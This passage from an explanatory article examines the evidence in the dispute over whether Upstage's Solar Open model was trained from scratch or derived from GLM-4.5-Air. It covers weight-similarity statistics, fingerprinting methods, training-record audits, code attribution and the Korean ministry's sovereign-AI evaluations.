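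INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm weights match GLM-4.5-Air's almost perfectly, but this would not be evidence of how these weights behave under training if Prime Intellect had frozen them during fine-tuning. To check, Sionic AI compared the values one by one and found that over 90% had changed in each of the first three layers. The share fell below 10% from layer 13 onwards and reached 0.1% in deep layers. The average change was only about 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000001 around layer 40. The weights were therefore trained during fine-tuning and still kept their pattern.

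This makes it possible to say what each measure is worth as evidence. A finding should raise the odds of derivation by the factor

$$
\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{derived})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{independent})}
$$

A cosine similarity of 0.95 or more is very likely whether or not Solar Open derives from GLM-4.5-Air, so finding one hardly changes the odds. A correlation near zero is expected for independent models and would be very surprising after ordinary fine-tuning, so it counts heavily against Ko's claim.

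The comparison has only two controls, one derivative and one unrelated model. A separate dispute in the same state project provides another example of real reuse. Korea Times' *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* (2026) reported that a vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model, the component that turns images into data the model can use, had a cosine similarity above 99.5% with one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means first, was still above 98.9%. It also stayed high for INTELLECT-3. According to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*, Naver had used Alibaba's encoder with its weights.

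Some figures in the re-analysis are inconsistent. Sionic AI writes that the cosine similarity reaches 0.99 at layer 27, but its detailed table gives the matched layers an average of 0.9497 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. A single layer at 0.99 would raise the standard deviation to about 0.006. The near-zero correlation matters more than these details, and it agrees with what Upstage reported. Readers can repeat the calculation because all four models are public and Sionic AI describes its scripts.

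### What the LayerNorm comparison leaves open

Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can neither establish nor rule out that Solar Open derives from GLM-4.5-Air. One reason is that the main comparison covers only about 190,000 parameters, less than 0.0002% of the model. Upstage gave 0.0004%, presumably because it counted both sets of LayerNorm weights in each layer (2 × 48 × 4,096 is about 393,000, or 0.0004% of 102.6 billion).

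That small percentage is only the share of Solar Open's parameters that Ko examined. KoreaTechDesk misreported it as the share that matched GLM-4.5-Air. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive made the opposite mistake, arguing that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models. Ko's LayerNorm comparison didn't cover those parameters, so it can't show that they differ.

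This evidence therefore does not rule out partial reuse. A developer could copy another model's experts, which hold most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, and reinitialize the LayerNorm weights. Upstage later built Solar Open 2 with a small share of weights from its predecessor, so old and new weights can be combined in practice. The evidence also does not cover extended training. INTELLECT-3 stayed very close to its parent, and Sionic AI did not test a derivative trained on trillions of further tokens.

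Someone could also hide a copy by reordering it, because the order of a network's 4,096 hidden dimensions is arbitrary. If a developer swaps dimensions 7 and 912 everywhere they occur, the model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. In the small example above, *b* is *a* with every entry moved one place to the right, so a copy of *a* renumbered this way would have a correlation of zero with the original.

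For Solar Open, however, figures in the re-analysis rule out plain reordering. Reordering a list doesn't change its mean, minimum or maximum. Sionic AI found that the LayerNorm weights of GLM-4.5-Air average about 1.0 and range from roughly 0.5 to 2.0, while those of Solar Open average 0.3 to 0.4 and range from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

A copier could get around that as well. The model multiplies the rescaled list *y* by further weight matrices, so halving every γ and doubling the weights in those matrices leaves the output unchanged. Each dimension can also be rescaled by a different factor. By combining this with reordering, a developer could give a copied model almost any LayerNorm weights.

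This would require deliberate concealment, which is a different accusation from Ko's. He argued that the copying was visible in the LayerNorm weights. A suspicion that Upstage disguised those weights would need evidence other than their supposed resemblance to Zhipu's.

In a later post, which Asia Business Daily quoted, Ko wrote that the token embeddings of the two models had "virtually the same distribution". Token embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each entry in its vocabulary. Two sets can have the same distribution, with similar proportions of large and small values, even if every token's numbers differ between them. Ko attributed the resemblance to similar model structures and training code, so by his explanation it was not a sign of copied weights.

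A more useful test would compare the two models' embeddings for each token that appears in both vocabularies. It would involve far more parameters than the LayerNorm comparison, although reordering could defeat it too.

### Fingerprints that survive reordering

Researchers have developed fingerprinting methods for recognising a model's descendants even after someone has rearranged the weights. Sionic AI recommends two of them, HuRef and REEF, for Solar Open and for open models in general.

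HuRef, by Boyi Zeng and colleagues, starts from the observation that the direction of a model's full parameter vector changes little in fine-tuning. Comparing that direction directly would fail on a reordered copy, so HuRef multiplies matrices together in combinations from which the order cancels. One combination uses the embeddings *E* of a chosen set of tokens and two matrices from the attention step, *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub>:

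$$
M = E\,W_Q W_K^{\top} E^{\top}
$$

Suppose a copier reorders the hidden dimensions with a permutation matrix *P*, which only changes positions. The embeddings become *EP*, and the attention matrices become *P*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sub>Q</sub> and *P*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub>. Multiplying out gives

$$
(EP)(P^{\top}W_Q)(W_K^{\top}P)(P^{\top}E^{\top}) = E\,W_Q W_K^{\top} E^{\top}
$$

because *PP*<sup>⊤</sup> is the identity matrix. The copy and the original have the same *M*, whatever order the copier chose. Each row and column of *M* belongs to a token instead of a hidden dimension. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air have different vocabularies, so an analyst would have to build *M* from tokens that both contain.

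REEF, by Jie Zhang and colleagues, compares what the models compute. The analyst feeds the same *n* texts to both models and records the internal representation of each text at a given layer. For each model, this gives an *n* × *n* table of how similar it makes every pair of texts. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, computed from representations with their means subtracted, a standard form of the measure REEF uses, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

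$$
\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}
$$

This is again cosine similarity, but it compares tables of how similar the texts are to one another. Reordering a model's hidden dimensions doesn't change those similarities, and if all of its representations are multiplied by one constant, the constant cancels out of the fraction. The models can also have different numbers of layers or dimensions.

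CKA scores, like Ko's cosine similarities, need to be compared with scores for unrelated models. Two capable models may represent the same texts in similar ways because they were trained on similar material. Solar Open's training data included text generated by other open models, which could raise its similarity to them without any reuse of weights. A useful analysis would compare Solar Open's similarity to GLM-4.5-Air with its similarity to another model, such as gpt-oss-120b, and compare both results with the score for INTELLECT-3.

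Sionic AI did not run HuRef or REEF on Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, and left that work for later. Upstage's reported rebuttal on the weights also went no further than the LayerNorm comparison. HuRef needs only the published weight files. REEF also requires running both models, which takes several large processors but no cooperation from either company.

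## Evidence from training records, code and design, and how the dispute ended

Published weights are only the end result of training, so Upstage answered Ko with records of the training itself.

### The public session of 2 January

The day after Ko's post, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented the records in Gangnam, Seoul. Digital Today counted about 70 people from industry and government at the session and about 2,000 concurrent viewers on YouTube. Kim called the allegation false and demanded an apology.

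Kim showed training logs, loss curves and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. According to KoreaTechDesk, Solar Open's loss started high and gradually fell, while its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose steadily. Kim said training had started from "blank parameters" and taken three months, and compared the records to a parenting diary.

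The news reports are less clear about what outsiders could examine. The Asia Business Daily wrote that Upstage disclosed the entire training record, whereas Digital Today described the disclosure as "key development data". In a statement quoted by Venture Square, Upstage also promised to disclose its code and experimental environment "to the extent necessary". None of these outlets reported that Upstage let anyone download the logs or checkpoints, or named an outside expert who had tested them. The audience at the presentation could question Kim, but would have had little chance to check whether a curve on a slide was genuine.

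### What a training record can prove

A complete series of checkpoints documents a model's history, which can only be inferred from a similarity score between two finished models. If Upstage had started from GLM-4.5-Air, the first checkpoint would contain Zhipu's weights, perhaps rearranged. A genuine, unbroken series from random weights to the released model would practically rule out derivation, including the partial or disguised copying that a LayerNorm comparison can miss.

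A loss curve alone is weaker evidence. An untrained model gives each of the 196,608 tokens in Solar Open's vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near

$$
-\ln\frac{1}{196{,}608} \approx 12.2
$$

A high starting loss is consistent with Kim's account, but a copied model with a new vocabulary would also start with a high loss, because it would predict poorly until it had learned new token embeddings. The two cases differ in how quickly the loss falls.

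Upstage later measured this effect while preparing Solar Open 2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* compares two 200-billion-parameter test models, one of which started with 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open. That model reached a loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the one with entirely random weights needed 21.5 billion. Solar Open's pre-training run was about 900 times longer than that, so a difference of this size would be invisible on a curve of the full run, and an examiner would need the detailed log of the first few hundred steps to see it.

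The test scores are more useful evidence. The *Solar Open Technical Report* shows that Solar Open took about 11 trillion training tokens to match GLM-4.5-Base in English. A model that began with most of Zhipu's weights should have recovered that ability much sooner. If the reported scores are genuine, they are hard to reconcile with Ko's claim.

A company could easily invent a loss curve, because it is only a list of numbers. Convincing checkpoints are harder to fake. A forger could mix random numbers with the finished weights in changing proportions, but further training from one of these mixtures would not lead to the next. Training a second time from scratch would cost about as much as training the model honestly and would produce a different model.

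An auditor with access to Upstage's files could check the record in four steps:

1. Generate the starting weights again from the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, and compare them with the first checkpoint.
2. Run several checkpoints on the same text and compare their losses with the log.
3. Restart training from a few checkpoints, with the original data in the original order, and see whether the results match the next saved weights.
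4. Follow the series through mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the weights on Hugging Face.

The third step is the most demanding, but an auditor would only need to repeat small samples of the training run. Upstage processed about 55 million tokens per training step for most of pre-training. At the top speed Upstage reported, 480 GPUs would take about 16 seconds per training step, so repeating 100 of the roughly 360,000 steps would take less than half an hour. The results would match closely but not exactly, because large clusters introduce small rounding differences. Upstage would also have to provide the training data and the optimiser's state (the running averages that AdamW, its training algorithm, keeps for each weight).

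The GPU supplier's usage records would provide a separate check. Pre-training on 19.7 trillion tokens takes months on hundreds of processors, while ordinary fine-tuning takes far less computing time. Upstage would have had difficulty falsifying these records, though they couldn't prove what it had computed.

### Shared code

Ko made a second claim after deleting his analysis of the weights. According to Asia Business Daily, he wrote that Upstage appeared to have used most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code unchanged, and that developers customarily disclose such a source from the start. Kim replied that major open-model developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. The technical report names TorchTitan, an open-source framework, as the basis of Upstage's training software.

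The public evidence concerns inference code, which runs a finished model. Kim acknowledged that Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make Solar Open easier to run. He denied that the company had manipulated the licence and said it had updated the wording to cite the source accurately.

One credit in the model file was wrong, however. The file named the dense version of GLM-4 as its source, but a user on the discussion page for Upstage's *Solar-Open-100B* found that its expert layers, router and handling of word positions more closely resembled the code for the mixture-of-experts version. That code also used the same distinctive variable name, `e_score_correction_bias`.

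Upstage's maintainers agreed. They had prepared a corrected file but were also adding Solar Open to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, which generates such files automatically. They decided to keep the old file until that work was finished, then delete it. This was practical, but it left a credit Upstage knew was wrong on a page that people were already searching for signs of copying.

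The Transformers version of Solar Open explicitly reuses code from GLM. Its source file (Hugging Face, 2026) defines the expert layers, normalisation and overall model as GLM-4 MoE classes (reusable blocks of code) under new names, and several of these add nothing to the originals. The attention code comes from Llama, Meta's family of models. The file sets Solar Open's own vocabulary size, number of layers, number of attention heads and expert width.

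This code contains no trained weights. It determines which multiplications and additions the computer performs, and the weights are the numbers it performs them on. The same program can load random numbers, GLM-4.5-Air's weights or weights that another company trained independently, so shared code doesn't prove shared weights. If it did, Solar Open would have to derive from Llama as well. Someone could also copy a model's weights and write new code to run them.

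Attribution is a separate obligation. Section 4 of the Apache License 2.0 requires anyone who distributes modified code to:

- include a copy of the licence
- mark the files they changed
- keep the relevant copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices
- pass on the attributions in the original's NOTICE file, if it has one

The licence does not require a developer to explain in a comment which model inspired the code. Whether Upstage's mistaken credit breached the licence depends on which notices the adapted file contained and whether Upstage kept them. A missing notice would be a fault in how Upstage distributed the code, not evidence that it had further trained Zhipu's weights.

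### Shared design

The two models have similar designs, but they are not identical:

| Feature | Solar Open | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Experts per expert layer | 128, plus one shared | 128, plus one shared |
| Layers | 48 | 46 or 47 |
| Dense layers at the start | none | yes |
| Vocabulary | 196,608 | about 151,000 |

The layer count for GLM-4.5-Air varies because Sionic AI used 47 layers in one comparison and 46 in another.

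The matches are weak evidence of copying. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE has the same hidden size, and Upstage openly based its expert layout on earlier models. Developers publish these settings so that others can learn from them, and a company with three months of computing time has good reason to use settings that already work.

The differences are somewhat stronger evidence against simple fine-tuning, which normally doesn't change a model's structure. To turn GLM-4.5-Air into Solar Open, Upstage would have had to add layers, replace the dense ones and fit a new vocabulary. Developers can do all of this, so the differences don't rule out derivation, but it would be a more elaborate process than the copying and fine-tuning that Ko described.

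Upstage overstated how distinctive its design was. The technical report lists four distinguishing choices, starting with the absence of dense layers, although it says Upstage followed gpt-oss-120b on this point. Another is an "intermediate size" of 10,240, a setting that normally gives the width of a dense layer, but Solar Open has no dense layers. Hugging Face's code removes the setting.

Kim also cited the vocabularies as evidence of independence. He said the two models shared about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. The shared entries make up about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary. Both figures support his claim that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the model, because a company could attach a new tokenizer to copied weights and retrain the embeddings.

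### What "from scratch" covers

At the session, Kim defined "from scratch" narrowly, to mean that a developer could borrow ideas about architecture or the style of inference code but could not use another model's trained weights. Upstage had used the phrase more broadly when it released Solar Open. In Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*, the company said it had carried out the entire process independently, from building the data to training the model.

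The ministry's rules fell between these definitions. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reported that the call for proposals required a domestic model whose developers carried out everything from design to pre-training, and excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. The newspaper's own definition also included data collection and processing.

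Solar Open meets these definitions to different degrees:

| Part | Source, according to Upstage | Weights only | Data and design too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | random starting values | meets it | meets it |
| Design | Upstage's choices, partly modelled on other systems | no requirement | partly meets it |
| Training data | collected text and text written by Upstage's and others' models | no requirement | partly meets it |
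| Difficulty classifier | answers from GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-30B and Solar Pro 2 | no requirement | partly meets it |

The classifier influenced Solar Open only indirectly, by helping select material for mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This use of GLM-4.5-Air did not require training Solar Open to imitate that model's answers.

Synthetic text is a bigger problem for the broad definition. Upstage trained Solar Open directly on solutions that other open models had written, and about 80% of its mid-training data was synthetic. Training on such text can pass some of those models' knowledge and behavior to Solar Open, even though it copies none of their weights. Upstage does not name all the models, so a reader can't tell whether GLM-4.5-Air was among them.

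Learning from another model's answers saves some of the work that went into that model, so it could fall under the ministry's later objection to "free-riding" on another developer's training. But a strict ban on this would be difficult to apply, since ordinary web text now includes a great deal of AI writing. It would also deprive Korean developers of a practical way to make up for the shortage of Korean text.

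Two professors told Digital Today what they thought independence should require. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University emphasised avoiding technological dependence, especially for systems in core infrastructure, and wanted the government to define its criteria more precisely. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University questioned whether "from scratch" should be central at all. He thought the important question was whether Korea had the rights and control to modify and operate a model by itself. Because GLM-4.5-Air is open-weight, a fine-tuned version might meet his test if its licence allowed that use, though it would fail the ministry's.

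### The apology and the official response

Ko apologised within two days of the session for raising suspicions without rigorous checks. The Asia Business Daily dated his statement to 3 January, while Venture Square dated it to 2 January. He accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values was not enough to establish shared weights. He said he had gone public before completing further verification because the model was a matter of national discussion.

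Ko's apology ended the public dispute, but his concession was about his own evidence. He had not examined the complete training record, so the apology adds little to the case that Solar Open started from random weights.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, praised both sides on 3 January. He described the dispute as proof that the Korean AI industry could correct itself, Digital Today reported. Ha Jung-woo, the presidential secretary for AI policy, agreed with him "100%".

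Ha's support deserves less weight because of his connection to Upstage. Ha owned shares in the company while in office, according to *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* (Jun, 2026). He had received them for advisory work that began in 2021. Upstage said he returned 4,444 unvested shares and placed the other 5,556 in a blind trust, as the public ethics law required. Political opponents alleged a conflict of interest, while Upstage said the arrangements followed standard procedures.

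### The evaluations

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user assessments for 25. LG AI Research came first in all three, according to BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*. Upstage and SK Telecom also advanced. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold.

Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but failed on independence. In the ministry's briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said that Naver had used the weights of existing open models for its video and audio encoders. Naver had kept the weights frozen, meaning it did not train them further. The company replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended.

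The briefing clarified that a team had, at minimum, to initialise its model's weights and train them itself, although it could use open-source software. It remained unclear whether a team could use a foreign encoder if it fine-tuned it. Officials criticised Naver for leaving foreign weights unchanged, which might suggest that further training would have helped, but a fine-tuned encoder would still not have started from newly initialised weights. The ministry promised more specific rules, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done.

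Officials said they had verified the technical reports of all the other teams and found that these teams had designed and trained their own models. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom acknowledged references, but regarded this as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical reason to fail them. The decision supports Upstage on the question of weights, but it would be stronger evidence if the ministry had also described inspecting the checkpoints, because Upstage wrote its own technical report. Before the evaluation, KoreaTechDesk had reported that Upstage's model would undergo additional verification, but the officials did not explain at the briefing what that involved.

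Upstage passed the second round on 18 August, along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom. The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined later, by what it called a narrow margin. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, noted Motif's strong results on global benchmarks. The experts praised Upstage for its plans to bring its AI to services such as the Daum web portal and for its work with the Korean chipmaker FuriosaAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026). In January, the ministry planned to choose two finalists by the end of 2026. By October, it expected to choose them in February 2027, as Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

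### Solar Open 2's inherited weights

Solar Open 2, which Upstage released a month before the second-round decision, did reuse trained weights, but they came from Upstage's own model. The company took 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open, or about 2.3% of the new model, and listed them by component:

| Component | Parameters transferred |
|---|---|
| Attention | 3.33 billion |
| Token embeddings and output layer | 1.61 billion |
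| Shared experts | 0.75 billion |
| Normalisation layers | less than 0.01 billion |

Nearly all the other weights belonged to the 320 routed experts in each layer, which started from random values. Upstage kept the old tokenizer partly because an identical vocabulary let it transfer the embeddings. Solar Open 2 is therefore not entirely from scratch under the narrow definition. But if Solar Open itself was independent, the inherited weights would not make Korea dependent on a foreign developer.

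This disclosed derivation also offers a better test for the original dispute than INTELLECT-3, the known derivative that Sionic AI used. INTELLECT-3 had only been fine-tuned, while Solar Open 2 inherited normalisation weights from Solar Open and then trained on about 12 trillion more tokens. Comparing the two Solar models' normalisation weights would help show whether their pattern survives such long training.
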